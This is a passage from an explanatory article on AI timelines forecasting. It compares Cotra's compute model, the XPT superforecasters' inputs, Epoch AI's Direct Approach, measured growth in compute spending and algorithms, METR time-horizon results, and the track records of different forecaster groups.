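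AI that falls short of TAI may also bring the affordability date forward, by earning enough to pay for larger training runs or by helping engineers make computation cheaper. One generation of AI can therefore be in wide use before anyone can afford to train the next. According to the AI Futures Project, coding agents had rapidly become much more useful and popular by April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was still two years away.

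### From automated research to other work

A current argument about delays concerns the step from one working system to the next. In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive first, and they see a good chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow within months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the AI Futures Model treats the second system as just another milestone of AI research. People with later timelines usually dispute this because they think outside obstacles, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields other than AI research, will delay the second system. A company's AI researchers can run experiments on its own computers, but they can't obtain years of records from hospitals or building sites by thinking faster.

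METR's report on Anthropic, the main evidence for the November forecasts, is about the speed of AI research. As Tadepalli points out, someone who already expected data from other fields to be the bottleneck has no reason to change their mind because of the report. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position.

This objection is strong against dates for white-collar automation but much weaker against dates for automated AI research. It also applies to Cotra's 2022 argument for an earlier date, which relied on automated AI researchers building the AI scientist she had originally pictured. The lack of datasets she worried about in 2020 could become a problem again at that later step.

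### As fast as is technically feasible

Some dates also depend on an assumption about what people will do. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus's strong AGI question has no such condition. It will resolve in whatever year the system arrives, so forecasters have to allow for wars, regulation and investors running out of money.

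A forecast that applies only if something else happens is a conditional forecast. Alexander gives a simple example. An ordinary question asks whether the Democrats will win the next election, while a conditional one asks how a win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. To turn a conditional forecast into an overall one, the forecaster also needs to know how likely the condition is and what will happen if it fails:

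overall chance = P(C) × chance if C + (1 − P(C)) × chance if not C

Suppose someone thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, but only a 10% chance if there is a serious slowdown. If they put the chance of a serious slowdown at 25%, their overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. They could agree with the AI Futures Project that the system will probably arrive in 2027 without a slowdown, and still give an overall median later than 2027.

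The size of the correction depends on how likely a slowdown is, which the group deliberately leaves out. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the group argues that the conditional forecast is more informative than one that tries to allow for various levels of slowdown. That makes sense for readers deciding whether to slow AI down, since they need to know what would happen otherwise. It is less helpful for someone choosing a career or a pension, who needs a forecast that accounts for a possible slowdown.

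The group's earlier forecasts are harder to interpret. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the members admit that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. Some of the differences between members' medians before August may therefore come from different assumptions about governments.

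The wording changed again in November, when Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If investors lost confidence and stopped paying for data centres, development would no longer be going as fast as is technically feasible, as the earlier wording required, but nobody would have slowed it deliberately. Taken literally, the new wording means the November forecasts should allow for such a loss of funding.

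The November post also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, though its forecast assumes no such pause. The two positions are consistent, just as a doctor can recommend treatment and also predict what will happen if the patient refuses it. But if companies did pause early in 2027, the absence of the predicted AI researcher would not be evidence that the forecast was wrong.

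### From LEAP's conditional date to an overall one

LEAP panellists instead gave the year they expected AGI if it came before 2100, and they could allow for wars and regulation within that period. If the condition fails, AGI hasn't arrived by 2100, so the last term of the formula is zero for every earlier year. The overall chance of AGI by any of those years is therefore the conditional chance multiplied by the probability that AGI comes before 2100.

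For experts, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% and gives the quartiles for the conditional date, which convert as follows:

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The last column reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts this overall median at about 2057. Forecasts of this kind usually give less probability to later years, so the true curve probably rises faster at first and crosses 50% slightly earlier.

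The overall median is sensitive to the assumed 80% chance of AGI this century. If that chance were 95%, the conditional chance would only have to reach about 53% for the overall chance to reach 50%, and the overall median would be about 2052. If it were 60%, the conditional chance would have to reach 83%, which would put the median beyond 2065. If it were below 50%, there would be no overall median this century, however early the conditional date was.

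The same calculation can give a rough limit on how much a slowdown would delay the median. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a slowdown that would rule out AGI for many years, the overall median is again the 62.5th percentile of the forecast without a slowdown. A milder slowdown would move the median less.

### Why group medians do not combine exactly

The figure of 2057 would be right for a single person who gave the experts' median answer to every question. But the panel has hundreds of people, and the expert who gave the median probability may have given a date far from the median.

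Two invented panels of three people show how much this can matter. In both, the median probability of AGI before 2100 is 80% and the median conditional date is 2050. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person's conditional chance rises by 25 percentage points every 15 years after their median:

| Panel | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it comes | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 2050 | 2050 |
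| First | 80% | 2040 | 2047 |
| First | 60% | 2070 | 2090 |
| Second | 100% | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second | 80% | 2040 | 2047 |
| Second | 60% | 2050 | 2070 |

The median of the overall dates is 2050 in the first panel and 2070 in the second. Combining the group medians gives about 2057 for both. The panels can't be told apart from the published medians, which don't show which probability belongs with which date.

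In a real panel, people who doubt that AGI will come this century probably also expect it later if it does come. If panellists fall in exactly the same order on both questions, the same person is in the middle on both, and the shortcut works much better. The error for LEAP is likely to be smaller than in these examples, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. The institute could convert each panellist's forecast separately and then take the median of the results.

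AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* examines how similar choices affect the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It recommends showing the range covered by the middle half of respondents' individual curves, instead of the random selection of curves shown in earlier charts. A similar chart for LEAP would need the overall curves, which include each person's chance of no AGI before 2100.

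## How fast compute, spending and algorithms were expected to grow

Forecasters who agree on how much computation an event requires can still disagree about when developers will be able to afford it. The XPT measured this disagreement by asking participants to forecast three inputs to Cotra's 2020 model, which were the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and left Cotra's estimates of how much computation TAI needs unchanged.

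### The superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

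Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar comes from her 2022 revision. Hadshar calculated the superforecasters' halving and doubling times from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 (2024 and 2030 for algorithms).

The forecasts differ most on spending. If the largest training run costs $35 million in 2024 and the cost doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050. Cotra expected a run costing more than three times that much by 2025.

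With these inputs, the model gives the following probabilities that somebody can afford the computation for TAI:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

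The aggressive row combines cheap chips, high spending and fast algorithmic progress, each at the edge of the superforecasters' 90% range. The resulting probability for 2050 is still lower than with Cotra's own inputs. The same combination of the XPT experts' forecasts gives 51%.

Hadshar's wider review of the XPT's timelines gives the superforecasters' median as about 2080 instead of 2090. But 2090 fits the model's probabilities better, since a straight line between 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 crosses 50% in 2088.

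The medians are forty years apart, although the growth rates look similar. Together, the superforecasters' three rates multiply effective compute by about 2.0 a year, and Cotra's multiply it by 2.1 to 2.5. But the superforecasters start with much less compute. Their budget and price for 2024 buy 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while Cotra's for 2025 buy about 150 times as much.

The superforecasters also expect a larger share of growth to come from algorithms than Cotra does, and Cotra's model caps the total improvement from algorithms. Once algorithms reach that cap, growth comes only from cheaper chips and larger budgets, at 1.29-fold a year on the superforecasters' figures and 1.74-fold on Cotra's. Hadshar found that making the superforecasters' algorithmic progress 1.7 times slower hardly changed the results, which fits this explanation.

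Part of the disagreement comes from how the questions were worded. The XPT question on hardware used the retail price of a chip, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay two to three times less. That accounts for roughly half of the fivefold gap in FLOP per dollar. The question on algorithms was about training an image classifier to a standard that researchers had reached in 2012, and Cotra expected faster progress on such a narrow task than towards TAI.

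Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute warn that the model's output is not the superforecasters' own view. The superforecasters' comments during the tournament suggest that they would have rejected the model's assumptions, and their direct answers about TAI in the later survey were far lower than the model's output.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the exercise left out the most important input, the amount of computation required. When he used his own estimate of that amount and kept Cotra's other numbers, he got a median of around 2030. The exercise is still useful to anyone who accepts Cotra's estimate, because they have to choose between dates forty years apart.

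### The same forecasts in the Direct Approach

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's model, which takes its compute requirement from scaling laws:

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic gain per year | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
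| Growth in that cost per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The superforecasters' inputs make the model's median date 29 years later, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow slowly. The starting cost has little effect. As in the first exercise, these dates are the model's output, not the participants' own forecasts.

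Hadshar says that the XPT's ranges for both growth rates lie entirely outside Epoch AI's. This is clearly true for spending. For algorithms, the post gives two versions of Epoch AI's range. The experts' range just overlaps the version in the table but not the other, which starts at 2.2-fold.

The XPT ranges also look too narrow. Hadshar calculated the low end of spending growth from people's low forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and the high end from their high forecasts. As an invented example, suppose someone expects the largest run to cost $20 million to $100 million in 2024 and $100 million to $1.5 billion in 2050. Spending would grow 6.4% a year between the two low forecasts and 11% a year between the two high ones. But the same forecasts also allow for a rise from $20 million to $1.5 billion, which is 18% a year. Even 18% is only about half of Epoch AI's lowest rate.

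Epoch AI's default assumptions about spending growth were already conservative. Hadshar also cites a historical estimate that the cost of final training runs grew about threefold a year from 2009 to 2022. The superforecasters were therefore predicting an abrupt slowdown from that trend.

### Why the superforecasters expected small training runs

Most people who gave low spending forecasts started from the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. People who gave high forecasts looked for a ceiling, such as the budgets of large companies, and assumed spending would climb quickly towards it. Cotra had taken the second approach. The leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, had market values about ten times as large, and could borrow against them. She concluded that one of them might spend $100 billion on computation for a final training run in 2040.

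The teams on the low side argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years and that major companies were cutting costs. They expected a shortage of data to keep language models small, and cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the cost of any growth. Some suspected that companies had paid for recent large runs partly for status. Teams generally agreed that a training run shouldn't last more than a few months, which limits how much computation it can use.

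However, the superforecasters' starting point was too low. They forecast $35 million for the end of 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 by August 2022, before the tournament closed. OpenAI had not released GPT-4 or published its cost at the time, which partly explains the error. Less excusably, some participants used old data to forecast chip prices and unknowingly predicted that computation would cost more in future than it already did.

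Teams that expected higher spending said that AI would attract more money as it created more value, that rich companies were competing hard, and that a government might start its own project. Cotra also thought companies might keep their most expensive training runs secret, and that these could cost two to eight times as much as the public ones. Even multiplied by eight, the superforecasters' figure is $280 million.

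The experts' initial spending forecasts in the tournament were much higher than the superforecasters'. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs by less. The experts' original forecasts were closer to what happened, so the debate made them less accurate on this question. They may have deferred to people with better forecasting records, although those records were weak evidence of skill at predicting AI companies' budgets.

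### Hadshar's choice between the inputs

In a personal assessment, separate from the work with the institute, Hadshar agreed with Cotra on chips and spending and with the superforecasters on algorithms. Hadshar distrusted the XPT's spending forecast mainly because spending on GPT-4 had already exceeded it. But Hadshar thought Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2025 was somewhat too high, and chose $650 million instead, with the cost doubling every three years.

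For algorithms, Hadshar relied on a 2022 paper that found the computation needed for a given result was halving every nine months. The study Cotra had used gave a halving time of 13 to 16 months. Hadshar kept most of Cotra's allowance for slower progress on general tasks and settled on a halving time of 1.3 to 2.3 years.

With these choices, Cotra's model gave a 53% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050, slightly higher than with Cotra's own inputs. Hadshar declined to adopt this figure as a forecast because she had not examined the compute requirement. The result does show that a careful reader of both sides' arguments in 2023 would have ended up much closer to Cotra than to the XPT, though still with a median around 2050.

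### What developers spent

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. That is eleven times the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 and 40% of Cotra's for 2025. Some company may have paid for a more expensive run later in 2025, but on this evidence Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5 at most, and much closer than the superforecasters'.

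Total spending on computation has risen faster still. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. These totals include infrastructure for experiments and for serving customers, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of one training run. But if a single run took 1% of a year's spending at Anthropic's current rate, it would cost about $400 million, more than the superforecasters' trend reaches in 2050.

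Whether the forecasts of compute per dollar were too low depends on whether they are compared with the best chips or with actual training runs. Epoch AI estimated that the best chips in 2023 offered 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, already above Cotra's figure for 2025 and six times the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Training runs get less compute per dollar because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $50 million, or about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. If prices then halved every two and a half years, a similar run in 2024 would have got about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, in line with the superforecasters' prediction.

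### Growth of 10.7-fold a year

Algorithmic progress was the largest surprise. Astral Codex Ten reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Training computation had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms had become 3.0 times as efficient each year, so effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which coincidentally equals the measured growth in training computation.

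Both were nearly right about spending and chip prices. They didn't account for companies training each model for longer, which added a little to the growth in compute. But they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was 200%.

In the simple formula, with twelve orders of magnitude to cross from 2020, the corrections have these effects:

| Growth rates used | Growth per year | Years needed |
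|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Only training computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.0 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

The date moves from late 2041 to late 2031, and correcting algorithms alone accounts for most of the change.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of six image classifiers. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest, from seven years earlier, to reach the same accuracy. She lowered this improvement of about 70% a year to 30% a year because she expected slower progress on a general task. Later research instead found that progress appears up to ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy old one, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains. About 30% of her error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from her adjustment, and the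 rest came from the study.

The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years is equivalent to growth of 54% a year. That was also far too slow, but closer than Cotra's figure on the input that turned out to matter most. They may have been lucky, since their question was about the same older image task. One team noted that nobody had submitted an entry to the task's public leaderboard, and the lowest forecasts were based on the assumption that nobody would work on it again.

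A constant 3.6-fold rate makes Cotra's near-term forecast look worse than it was, because it spreads out the steep early rise in spending that she expected. Her 2020 inputs can be compared with the measured growth rates, starting both from the 10^23 FLOP of the largest runs around 2020:

| For 2025 | Cotra's inputs | Measured growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
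| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 4-fold | 243-fold |
| Effective compute | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP |

She expected too much raw computation and far too little algorithmic progress, and the errors partly cancelled. By 2025 her forecast of effective compute was about nine times too low, which is less than one year of growth at the measured rate. Most of the gap between her median and current medians therefore comes from the slowdown she expected after 2025.

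### How Davidson's model got to 2030

Crox's changes to Davidson's model move its date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to 2030. The new growth rates alone move it only to late 2034.

The rest comes from a lower compute requirement. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then used Davidson's estimate of how much more compute full automation would take, and cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. That change alone moves the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. The published figure of 2030 is an average over three scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035. The central and conservative scenarios assume that growth slows somewhat.

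The growth rates are measurements, but the 2.5% is one person's judgement, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. His result is good evidence that Davidson's original growth rates were too low, but weaker evidence for 2030 in particular.

### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They have to infer it from how much better models become than their extra computation would explain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed:

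capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation when the training method stays the same, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Estimates of k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training method. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

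This is twice the rate in Crox's review, but it is very uncertain. The first two generations of Llama imply fivefold and fourfold progress a year and the third implies twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues regard with some suspicion. Their full range runs from no progress at all to fiftyfold a year. If training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the simple formula gives these results:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
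|---|---|
| None | 21.6 |
| 3-fold | 11.7 |
| 6-fold | 9.0 |
| 50-fold | 5.3 |

This method alone can't rule out even Cotra's 1.3-fold figure, but other studies make it unlikely, since their estimates for language models start at about twofold. The upper end of the range is harder to narrow, and it matters more for judging how early AGI might come.

The rate may also have changed over time. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of leading models began to rise nearly twice as fast in April 2024. They treat this finding cautiously, because their test falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories without one. If the change was real, a forecaster who knew the exact growth rate in 2022 would still have underestimated later progress.

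### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

New figures from Anthropic suggest that algorithms have contributed even more than these estimates imply. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by the company's chief science officer, Kaplan, says that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable available. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

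At the price OpenAI paid per operation for GPT-4, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $240 million, and today's chips should make it cheaper. The superforecasters who expected single runs to stay fairly small while algorithms improved were therefore partly right. They argued that total spending on computation might rise drastically without individual experiments growing much, which is close to what Anthropic describes. However, they were wrong to treat small runs as a sign of slow progress.

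The statement covers most Claude models, but Vladimir Nesov noted in a discussion that began in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the strongest ones could have used more compute. He had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for some of Anthropic's mid-sized models, but now thought the figure might be a quarter of that. He had halved his estimate of the hardware and concluded that Anthropic had probably used 16-bit arithmetic, which many chips run at half the speed of 8-bit. FLOP counts are hard to interpret without knowing the precision, yet compute models usually treat all operations as equal.

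Lower estimates of training computation don't necessarily mean that effective compute has grown more slowly. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a model's capability is set by its benchmark scores, so a lower computation estimate only attributes more of that capability to algorithms. If the model used a quarter of the computation that researchers assumed, the algorithmic term b has to be higher by 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23, which is about nine months of algorithmic progress at their rate. But Crox multiplied separate growth rates for computation and algorithms. If his computation rate is too high, his 10.7-fold estimate is too high as well, unless his algorithm rate is too low by the same factor.

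Measures that don't use FLOP also have gaps. Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses some of the progress that matters most for automating research.

### Whether the growth can last

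The XPT teams were premature in doubting that spending could keep growing, but they have to be right eventually. If Anthropic's annual spending on computation kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $600 billion in 2028. The company's actual commitments are smaller. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. The $448 billion averages roughly $105 billion a year, between two and three times the current rate. Anthropic can still sign more contracts, so this is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

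In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Epoch AI's Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth in AI compute. Chip supply is another possible constraint. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster, at 3.6-fold a year, for a while if companies train for longer or give each run a larger share of their chips, but they can't keep increasing either indefinitely.

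Under the simple formula, a complete halt in spending growth after 2026 would delay the date by only about three years, from late 2031 to late 2034. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until the end of 2026, it will have covered 7.2 of the twelve orders of magnitude. At that rate, the remaining 4.8 would take another 4.7 years. If budgets then stopped growing, but cheaper chips still added 40% a year and algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year and they would take 7.7 years.

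The delay would be longer if algorithmic progress slowed too. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a company with a fixed budget would probably find improvements more slowly. If algorithmic progress fell to 1.5-fold a year, close to the rate the superforecasters expected, effective compute would grow only 2.1-fold a year and closing the remaining gap would take about 15 years.

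## Forecasting records so far, and what agreement is worth

Chip prices and training budgets are among the few parts of a timelines forecast that anyone can already check. Forecasters have also made many short-range predictions about AI, including test scores and company revenue, and enough of these can now be scored to compare the groups' records. The records help to choose between AGI dates only if people who forecast AI's near future well are also better at forecasting its distant future.

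### The first 38 answers from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute picks out four that tracked AI's abilities, and gives the probability each group had put on what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
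| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The product of the experts' probabilities for the four results is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour if the results were independent. But largely the same advances in language models produced all four, and a person who underestimated those advances in 2022 would probably have missed every one. If the results count as a single surprise, the experts' lead is only a factor of two to four.

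The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance.

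The superforecasters may therefore have missed the AI results because they expect slow change in general, rather than because of anything they believed about AI. Expecting slow change is often accurate. Individual forecasters in the XPT were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

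The institute says the two rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is still mildly encouraging for compute models, which mostly extend trends. It supports extending growth rates for two or three years, but not estimating how much computation AGI needs, because that requirement has no trend to extend.

A more relevant test comes in 2030, when the Bostrom question first resolves and the superforecasters' forecast of 1% can be scored against the AI specialists' 9%.

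### Why missed benchmarks don't refute a late date

A superforecaster who missed all four AI results could still defend a date in the middle of the century. In an invented example, a forecaster expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and AGI 25 years later, in 2060, because doing a whole job is much harder than solving set problems. The medal came in 2025. If the forecaster still expects a 25-year wait, the AGI date becomes 2050. A date of 2030 would require a wait of only five years, and the medal is poor evidence about how long the wait will be.

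The misses count more against forecasters who gave late dates because they expected language models to stall. Several XPT teams made that argument, and they should have moved their dates much earlier.

Recent evidence suggests that the wait could be substantial. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capability, met the standard it sets for its employees.

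*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results from METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

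Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and much of mathematics. This is harder for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. A forecaster can therefore accept every benchmark result and still expect a long delay before AI has good judgement. But they need a reason other than failures in late 2026 to expect that delay to last decades.

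Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He reconstructs an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The ratios are less exact than they look, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of capability rather than from a direct measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its tests, before the November additions, were unreliable above 16 hours. Critics suggested that some of the companies' tasks might be impossible. If a quarter of them were, no system could reach 80% reliability on them.

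Naam's claim that clean tests exaggerate what AI can do at work is better supported, and METR largely agrees. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results against set criteria. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, who lacks an experienced colleague's knowledge of the project, could do in two hours.

### Forecasts since 2024

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collected forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, again above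 the average forecast, and AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The superforecasters on the panel thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander reports that as late as the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave this a 5% chance of happening that year.

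Some forecasts instead overestimated progress. *AI 2027* cites a survey in which people expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 81%. Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters have therefore mainly underestimated test scores and revenue, so their record is little help in judging predictions of when AI will transform the economy.

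### How LEAP's time-horizon forecast went wrong

LEAP's spring 2026 forecast that AI's 80% time horizon would reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year shows one way forecasters underestimate the pace of progress. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, already above the public's forecast of three hours. If time horizons were doubling every four months, they would have passed the experts' and superforecasters' medians about three weeks later.

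Going from 1.5 hours, the record when the survey opened, to the panel's median forecast of 3.5 takes 1.2 doublings. The panel allowed about 255 days for this, or roughly 210 days per doubling. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the same figure for the long-run trend but puts the 2025 doubling time at about 135 days. The panel's median therefore matched an extension of the long-run trend. At one doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of six.

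Todd thinks he made a similar mistake earlier. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. That was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the faster trend continued. His case also shows that "follow the trend" is incomplete advice, because a forecaster has to choose how far back the trend begins.

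Even a specialist can underestimate AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made in January 2026, when the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. She expected that task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. A model released soon afterwards was measured at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that measurement alone didn't prove her wrong.

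METR's trend is more reliable than its individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that is about five months of progress. This possible error is much larger than the difference between the 3.1 hours METR measured and the 3.5 hours superforecasters expected.

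Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

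### Metaculus dates that have passed

Metaculus has a good average score across all subjects, but neither of its main AGI questions has resolved. Some of the dates its users gave have passed. In spring 2023, the median forecast for the weak question was January 2026. At the turn of 2024–25, the lower quartile for that question was September 2025, and in February 2025 the lower quartile for the strong question was October 2026. No system had met either question's criteria by the time of Metaculus's latest medians.

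One median date passing isn't a failure, since a well-calibrated forecaster's median should be too early half the time. A committee could also rule that an earlier model had already qualified. Still, it is striking that the crowd's AGI date passed while forecasters kept underestimating test scores. The people who gave the 2023 median probably didn't foresee that an AI might solve a Millennium Prize Problem before anyone had settled whether it could pass their Turing test.

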